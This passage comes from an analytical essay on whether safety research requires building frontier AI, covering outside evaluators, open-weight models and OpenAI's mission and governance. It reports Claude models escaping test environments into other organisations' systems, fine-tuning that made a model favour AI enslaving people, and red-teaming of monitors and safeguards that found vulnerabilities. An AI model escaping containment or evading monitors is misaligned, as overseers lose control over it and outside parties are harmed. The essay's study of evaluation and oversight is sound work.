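Studying how safety changes as models grow requires models of different sizes, and developers of open-weight models often release several. Outsiders can therefore study most of the trend, but not the newest and largest models, where Anthropic expects sudden changes that smaller models would not reveal.

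Of Anthropic's reasons, the one about proving danger is the most awkward for the company, because researchers would get that proof only once a company already had the dangerous system. Anthropic also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. In that case, good results from today's frontier model would be weak evidence about its successor. Evidence of danger would be valuable, but only if it led somebody to stop.

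The first premise is therefore true of research into how the newest systems behave, but much less true of research into fixes for problems that researchers can already reproduce.

### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from typing questions into a chatbot to deciding how a company trains its next model.

| Access | What researchers can do | What they can study |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the answers | What a model can do, and how easily users can get round its safeguards |
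| Fine-tuning | Train a copy of the model further on their own data | How new training changes behaviour or brings out hidden abilities |
| Weights | Inspect and alter the model's parameters | What happens inside the model, and what it does without safeguards |
| Training checkpoints and data | Compare copies saved at different stages of training | When and why a behaviour began |
| Internal use | Read monitoring records, observe unreleased models at work and interview staff | What caused an incident, and whether the company follows its own rules |
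| Compute and control of training | Decide how to train a large model | Whether a new safety method works at full scale |

Researchers can have a higher level of access without having all the lower ones. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights but can't see how its developer uses it. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, work inside Anthropic. They can use Anthropic's internal systems but can't see the architecture of its models.

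Anthropic argued in a footnote to *Core views* that it had to develop models internally because querying models was not enough for work on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Outsiders can now do all three with open-weight models, but the argument still largely applies to the best closed models.

### Research inside and outside the companies

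*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) illustrates how much of a company's safety research depends on its own models. The study, part of an Anthropic fellowship, tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

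For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could read one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect one. One benchmark was hidden from the agents, to check that a method had changed the model's behaviour more generally.

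The agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers.

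The paper warns that this is not a direct comparison. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The improvements also made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. The paper's check for lost ability would have missed drops of that size.

Outsiders could have run nearly all of this by downloading the small models, renting a chip and paying for Claude. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 per failure, not counting chip rental. The research was done with a frontier model, but the models being studied were far behind the frontier.

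Another experiment did need a frontier company. The authors took an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and asked the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 to devise training data for it. After about 60 hours, the checkpoint's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This experiment is the most relevant to the future because companies may soon rely on one AI model to align a stronger one.

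Researchers outside the frontier AI companies made one of the best-known discoveries about alignment in 2025. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, and some of those answers favoured AI enslaving people. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training examples were changed so that the user asked for insecure code for a lesson. The team also found a weaker effect in an open-weight model. They needed only OpenAI's fine-tuning service and downloadable weights for this work. Researchers at OpenAI later examined GPT-4o's internal workings to look for the cause, which outsiders couldn't do.

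The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, often tests frontier models before their release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also found that getting past one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort as getting past those of a model released six months earlier.

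METR has done more of its work inside companies. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted risk report, an internal critique of it and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Both exercises found weaknesses that the companies' own staff could have found first.

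Full access doesn't guarantee that insiders will notice a problem. After Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, but says finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release remains hard.

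None of these studies compares inside and outside researchers on the same problem, so they can't show which group is more productive. They do suggest a division of labour. Outsiders can discover strange behaviour, develop remedies on small models and find faults in a company's defences. Insiders are better placed to find the causes of closed models' behaviour and to try a remedy on the next frontier model.

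### What outsiders learn from inside a company

The second premise is false if people who don't build frontier models can get the access they need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best test of this so far. From mid-August to late October, METR examined data on Anthropic's training runs, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic staff.

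METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR gave little weight to Anthropic employees' estimates that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

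Outsiders without this access had underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The public models alone were consistent with a single jump and an otherwise steady pace, and the acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models.

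METR also disagreed with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's own staff could have reached the same view, but readers have more reason to trust it from people the company doesn't employ.

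But the public has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His reason is plausible, but it applies to almost any good explanation of why AI is advancing quickly, so outsiders could face similar redactions whenever the subject matters most.

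### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic arranged that assessment before Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

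OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a passage from it saying that assessors would receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The table draws on Reuters for Anthropic's terms, and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones for OpenAI's.

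| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine human control | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
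| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise in METR's case, but OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Assessors who can speak only to approved staff have less access than employees normally do.

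OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing capable organisations when nobody had forced it to. But he says none of the four pilots covers what he considers an evaluator's primary task, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

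Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the terms do let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo may not be able to publish the information, but it can tell readers that OpenAI refused.

These arrangements contradict the second premise in the form Anthropic's argument depends on. Somebody has to build a frontier model before anyone can study it, but METR has deep access to one without building any. Safety-minded people could therefore press existing companies for access instead of founding another. Embedded evaluators mostly don't get compute or control over training, however. They can find out that a method fails, but only the company's own staff can put a better one into the next model. Anthropic made a version of this point in 2023, when it argued that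 safety research also needs an organisation able to build the results into real systems quickly.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give outside researchers the most freedom because nobody has to approve their experiments, but the technology they study is slightly older. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier. The frontier has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so a four-month lag is about 5 points. For comparison, Chen and colleagues list scores of 156 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 158 for their early Opus 4.8 checkpoint.

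That estimate compares publicly available models, but companies also have better ones they haven't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, someone working with open weights is seven months behind the company's researchers. The gap in capability also widens if progress has sped up. The right-hand column below assumes that the whole frontier now moves at 1.9 times its earlier pace, as Anthropic's models do on the company's own index, and that open-weight developers keep up.

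| Lag | Gap at 14 to 15 points a year | Gap at 1.9 times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, behind public models | About 5 points | About 9 points |
| 7 months, behind internal models | 8 to 9 points | About 16 points |

How much this lag matters depends on the research. Chen and colleagues worked with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, which were far more than four months behind the frontier, and found methods that also worked on somewhat larger models. But when a behaviour has just appeared in frontier models, even a short lag means researchers start studying it after the public is already exposed to it.

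Even when an open-weight model has the same score as a closed one, it has been trained differently, so it may have different faults, and a discovery about one company's model may not hold for another's. Having the weights doesn't give a researcher the monitoring records or access to the staff who could explain an incident. The researcher also needs chips to run a large model, and far more of them to retrain it. Outsiders can rely on open-weight models only as long as companies keep building near-frontier models and releasing their weights, which carries its own risks because anyone can then remove the safeguards.

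### Does the safety gained outweigh the acceleration?

A company that builds frontier models to study them also gives the world less time to prepare for them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 60 months and a new safety-minded company brings it forward by six. The world then has 54 months to do 60 months of safety research, so the company must raise the rate of useful research by 6 ÷ 54, or about 11%, to make up for the lost time. If dangerous AI were otherwise only 24 months away, losing six months would require a rise of 6 ÷ 18, or about 33%.

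The case for joining the race therefore gets harder to make as dangerous AI gets closer. In Anthropic's favour, *Core views* gives reasons why a month of research on nearly dangerous systems may be worth much more than a month on weak ones. But a faster race also shortens the time available to study those nearly dangerous systems.

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but nobody knows how much later the same abilities would have arrived without Anthropic. The harm is small if rivals would have reached them within weeks, but it could be large if Anthropic's success made rivals invest more.

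Anthropic could argue that automated research will shift the balance toward safety, because the AI that speeds up capability work can speed up safety work too. Chen and colleagues offer some support for this but also describe a way it could go wrong. Some alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment takes much longer, while capability researchers get quick feedback. Alignment would then keep improving, but more slowly than capability.

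On the present evidence, this is the weakest of the three premises. It may still be true, but Anthropic's four reasons don't address it, because they explain why frontier research is useful, not why it is worth the time lost. The case for doing safety research inside an existing company is much stronger, because another safety researcher there adds to the benefit without necessarily speeding up the company.

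### Permission and employment

Anthropic's defenders can object that outside research depends on the goodwill of the companies. The companies choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators who expect to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the team. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations.

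Money can create dependence too. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that the companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic is paying Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

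Insiders also need permission, and they have more to lose. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry the company will search their personal phones. That fear would harm outside research whoever is right about the dismissals, because evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look.

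METR exists partly because of this problem. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years. She told Time, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside.

More access won't help much if the tests are poor. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the test settings. Insiders use many of the same methods, so these problems limit them as well.

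A law could make outsiders less dependent on permission. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes that frontier developers be required to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. A company couldn't then refuse evaluation altogether, but it could still look for an undemanding evaluator. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its own arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away.

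## How has OpenAI's mission shaped its later choices?

OpenAI says on its *Our structure* page that its mission guides everything it does. Readers can check that claim against its record since 2015, because the company has published its principles and its reasons for several major decisions. OpenAI also decides how much outside evaluators may see.

### From open research to AGI

At its launch, OpenAI (2015) called itself a nonprofit research company and said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would share any patents with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions and encourage its researchers to publish. Altman, Musk and other backers had committed $1 billion. Beaty (2024) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI gave the same goal when it applied for charitable status in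 2016.

OpenAI's founders used the term "human-level AI" rather than AGI, and thought it could do society great good or great damage. By the time it came within reach, they wanted there to be a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of "its own self-interest".

OpenAI's 2015 announcement, as it appears on its website today, no longer includes the word "safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release the day it came out, when it said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's site a day later. The sentence now ends at "as possible", though the page still carries the 2015 date. The edit may only have been meant to fix an awkward phrase, but "safely" had limited how widely OpenAI promised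 to distribute AI.

The Charter of April 2018 made AGI the organisation's purpose and loosened both founding promises. OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and would probably publish less. Within a year it had acted on both points, withholding a model in February 2019 and creating a for-profit arm in March. Because OpenAI had rewritten its principles first, it could say each decision followed the Charter. Changing the principles first was more open than breaking a promise and explaining it afterwards, but the promises of 2015 had lasted little more than two years in their original form.

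### Making room for investors

Investors in the for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, could earn only a capped return. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board also kept control. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

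Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) was sceptical from the start, asking what would become of the organisation's stated intentions now that it had switched sectors.

The safeguards covered who would receive the profits and who would make decisions, but not what the company would work on. In 2019 OpenAI said it could create the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. It began selling access to its models the following year and released ChatGPT in 2022. Neither step broke the Charter, which has no rule about products, but they brought the commercial pressure that the 2019 plan was meant to delay.

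### GPT-2

The release of GPT-2 is the clearest case of OpenAI citing its Charter for a particular decision. GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version because people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It quoted the Charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and suggested that the GPT-2 decision might be an early example.

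Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote the post with colleagues. They called the decision an experiment and admitted they weren't sure it was right. They knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in May, August and November. In August it said it could still change its plan to publish the full model because of misuse of the version it had just released or a partner's findings. Meanwhile, several outside researchers had reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

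When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported that people surveyed by Cornell researchers had given the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a model half its size. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little risk. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

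OpenAI has since become more critical of its own caution. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes that caution to the company's old belief that AGI would arrive as a sudden leap, which led it to treat weak systems with "outsized caution". OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and prefers "iterative deployment", releasing each system and using what it learns to make the next one safer.

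Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the GPT-2 post, accused the company of rewriting history "in a concerning way". According to The Decoder, he argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. In April 2026 Altman partly agreed, calling the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but crediting it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

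Brundage has the better argument. The harm had not appeared by November, but in February it was still uncertain, and a precaution can be sensible even if it later proves unnecessary. Suppose serious misuse would have done 50 times as much harm as the nine-month delay. The delay would then have been justified if it had more than a 2% chance of preventing that misuse. Altman's own principles include caution under uncertainty and "relaxing constraints with more evidence", which fairly describes what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

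### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax return called Form 990. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the mission statements in the nine returns that OpenAI's nonprofit filed for 2016 to 2024. He points out that the wording has legal weight because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

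| Tax year | Stated aim | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole; share plans openly | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | Same, without the promise to share plans openly | Same | Yes |
| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | Same | Yes |
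| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely", plus the 2021 wording | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | None | No |

OpenAI's filing for 2024 was the first whose mission statement didn't mention safety. Every filing up to 2023 mentioned safe AI technology, according to the list in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Some press accounts, including Gioino's, get parts of this history wrong. Gioino writes that the word "safely" was in every earlier filing, but it was in only two. The title also counts six changes, but there were six wordings and therefore five changes.

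OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which bears Altman's name, is dated 17 November 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI announced its new corporate structure. The timing is part of the case for reading the change in its mission as a retreat from safety. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports Ebrahim's argument that OpenAI was signalling that profits now matter more to it than the safety of its products. He accepts that the company still mentions safety when it discusses its mission elsewhere, but says people will find it hard to hold the directors accountable for safety if the mission itself doesn't mention it.

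The other reading is that OpenAI went back to the wording of its Charter, which it had used in public since 2018 but not on its tax form. Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces the 2018 return, which an OpenAI officer signed in November 2019. The return lists the publication of the Charter among the year's achievements, yet gives the founding mission from 2015. OpenAI's articles of incorporation already contained the Charter's wording by April 2025, when critics of the restructuring quoted it from there. In the achievements section of the 2024 return, OpenAI still wrote of building AI "that safely benefits humanity", which it probably would have changed if it were trying to erase the word "safely".

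The second reading explains the new wording better, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI added "safely" in 2022 or changed the form when it did. Gioino quotes OpenAI's statement that its words had changed "to serve the same goal", but OpenAI (2024) was describing a much earlier change, so the statement can't explain this one. The shorter text also leaves out the Charter's separate promise to do the research needed to make AGI safe.

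OpenAI's decision to drop the phrase about financial return reflects a more definite change. The company could still defend the phrase in its tax return for 2023, because its for-profit arm capped investors' profits and had no obligation to pay them any. By the time it filed its next tax return, investors held shares with no cap on profits.

### The promise to stop competing

The Charter's most unusual commitment is to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. This offers a way out of a race in which two nearly level companies might each skip safety tests for fear that the other will win. If one gives up and helps, the leader can take its time. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with such a project even if its investors received nothing.

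OpenAI would have to decide that the other project was value-aligned, safety-conscious, close to AGI and ahead of its own. OpenAI defines none of these conditions in the Charter and names nobody to judge them. The decision would presumably fall to its directors, who would rely largely on information from the executives who would have to stop competing. The two-year trigger is only an example of what a typical condition "might" be. The details would depend on "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would have to agree to the help. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete.

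The suggested trigger also works badly when several companies are close together, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But no single rival would have the better-than-even chance that the example requires, so OpenAI would keep competing with all three.

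Altman has acknowledged that the situation changed. In a May 2025 letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he wrote that capped returns had made sense when it seemed there might be "one dominant AGI effort". He was discussing profits, but OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it rests on the same assumption.

Someone could still argue that Anthropic already meets the condition. It has the highest score on the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and METR found that its progress had sped up sharply. Altman said in early 2026 that AGI "feels pretty close", as quoted in The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now*. OpenAI could reply that it is ahead, in which case the promise doesn't apply, or that a company racing as fast as Anthropic isn't safety-conscious enough. Both replies are arguable,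 and OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met.

OpenAI has never publicly declared that a rival met the Charter's condition. Its directors came closest to acting on the idea in November 2023, when, according to press reports at the time, they asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and replacing Altman as chief executive. He declined. It isn't clear whether the directors had the Charter's promise in mind. They approached him during a crisis over Altman's leadership, not after finding that Anthropic was close to AGI.

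### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Only Sutskever worked for OpenAI. In the same announcement, the board said that OpenAI was structured to advance its mission and that the board remained committed to serving it.

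Almost everyone else with power over the company opposed the decision. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They accused the directors of lacking care for "our mission and employees", and said the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever, who had changed his mind and also signed the letter, later testified that Toner had said something to this effect.

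The directors were right that closing OpenAI could be consistent with its Charter. OpenAI can fulfil its mission by helping others to build beneficial AGI, so the mission doesn't require the company to survive. Their view also fits the founders' wish for an institution that could put everyone's good ahead of its own interests. But closing OpenAI would have served the mission only if what came next was better for humanity, and that weekend the directors had little reason to think it would be. Most of the staff would most likely have continued the same work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit board above them.

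Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed alongside two new directors. The tax records in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* list pay of $3,720 for Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for part of that week.

The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was a fight between safety and speed, as people often describe it. Toner wrote soon afterwards that the board had been concerned about its ability to supervise the company, not about slowing it down. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. The board that published those findings owed its position to Altman's return, but the findings agree with Toner's account on this point. Toner later added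 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board needed reliable information about safety to judge whether the company was keeping to its mission, so the dispute was relevant to safety even if no particular model caused it.

Questions about OpenAI's governance have followed Altman's fundraising ever since, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) observed.

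### The principles of April 2026

Altman's *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, keeps the mission but says much less about AGI. The term appears twice there and twelve times in the Charter, which is less than half as long. Altman organises the text around five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He emphasises giving people useful products and plenty of computing power.

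He leaves out the promise to stop and assist. The closest he comes is saying he expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" before it goes further. This could prove more useful than the old promise, because it doesn't depend on a single leader and covers problems that arise before AGI. But it commits OpenAI to less, since the company expects to continue after a pause, while the Charter would have it give up the race. The promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in August, so the company hasn't formally withdrawn it.

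The change fits OpenAI's view that AGI will emerge gradually. If AGI is one point in a long series of improving systems, nobody can say exactly when a rival is close to it, so a promise to help whoever is about to reach it first never clearly takes effect.

Altman also thinks OpenAI can trade the principles off against one another. He can imagine periods when it gives up some empowerment for more resilience, for example by restricting what users may do with a dangerous model. He promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change. The Decoder reads the principle of adaptability as reserving the right to change course. That is accurate, but OpenAI also changed course several times under the Charter. Promising to explain the next change is better than altering a tax form without comment.

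Altman also uses the principles to defend OpenAI's spending. He says the company buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is "relatively small", and builds data centres around the world, because it believes in universal prosperity. Cheap and plentiful AI could well make people better off. But a company that wanted only to dominate the market would build the same data centres, so outsiders can learn little from the spending about whether OpenAI is following its mission.

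### Three ways a mission affects a decision

A mission has the most force when it rules options out, and OpenAI's could do so after 2019 because the company had written it into contracts. In its filing for 2020, OpenAI quoted the cover sheet of the partnership agreement, which advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI added that the company had no duty to generate profits for them. Investors therefore had little legal ground to insist that the board put revenue ahead of safety. In 2023, the directors applied the same priorities to the company as a whole when they refused to treat its survival as a decisive reason to bring Altman back. These limits could last only as long as the agreements behind them, and the 2025 restructuring removed the caps on returns.

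More often, people use the same mission to justify opposite choices. OpenAI cited humanity's benefit both when it began as a nonprofit in 2015 and when it added a for-profit arm in 2019. When OpenAI (2025) defended its latest restructuring to California's attorney general, it quoted the mission and the Charter's claim that it must stay at the cutting edge. A month earlier, legal experts, nonprofit groups and former employees had quoted the mission to oppose the plan, writing in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) that "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission".

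Both sides accepted that AGI should benefit everyone, but they disagreed about whether more money would help OpenAI achieve this or give control of AGI to people seeking a profit. The mission can't settle that question, but it affects which arguments people can make in public. No OpenAI executive could defend a restructuring by saying only that investors would earn more. Having to argue from humanity's interests may lead executives to take those interests more seriously, or it may just teach them to describe commercial decisions in better language.

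Staff and outsiders can also judge a company by its mission, as OpenAI's employees did when they told the board that it lacked care for the mission. Such criticism is stronger when the company has made a specific commitment. Critics could cite the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" against a decision to take outside investment, and OpenAI had to explain how its capped returns were compatible with them. Showing that a decision fails to benefit "all of humanity" is much harder, because almost any product helps somebody and its wider effects may take years to appear.

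## Who can hold an AI company to its mission?

Only a few people can ask a court to hold an AI company to its mission, and who they are depends mostly on the company's legal form.

### What a stated purpose means in law

The directors of a charity must use its money and property for its stated purpose. The public is the beneficiary, so the state's attorney general enforces this duty. Donors usually can't sue over an unrestricted gift, and members of the public can't sue merely because the charity was supposed to help them. California also lets a charity's directors and officers sue, and the state's attorney general can authorise others to do so. A charity's purpose is therefore legally binding, but enforcement depends mostly on a public office that may choose not to act.

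In an ordinary corporation, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They can spend money on safety if they connect it to the company's long-term value, and judges rarely second-guess them, but they risk losing in court if they openly reject shareholders' interests. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, who had tried to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge held that they could not run a for-profit company on a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders.

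Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. But under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The directors will normally win if their decision was informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it.

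Anthropic accepts that this form is weak by itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that PBC status legally allows directors to balance public interests against profit, but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders.

| Legal form | What directors must serve | Who can usually sue over it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | The charitable purpose | The attorney general; in California, also the charity's directors and officers | OpenAI Foundation |
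| Public benefit corporation | A balance of shareholders, affected people and the stated benefit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | OpenAI Group, Anthropic |
| Ordinary corporation | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, but not over a mission to help humanity | Alphabet |

Selling shares to the public makes it easier to sue a PBC. When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 2% stake was therefore worth $22 billion, which very few investors could have raised. After the listing, a stake of $2 million, or about 24,000 shares, was enough to sue. Many more people can now bring a case, but only if they hold shares, and most shareholders would rather complain about too little profit than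 too little public benefit.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

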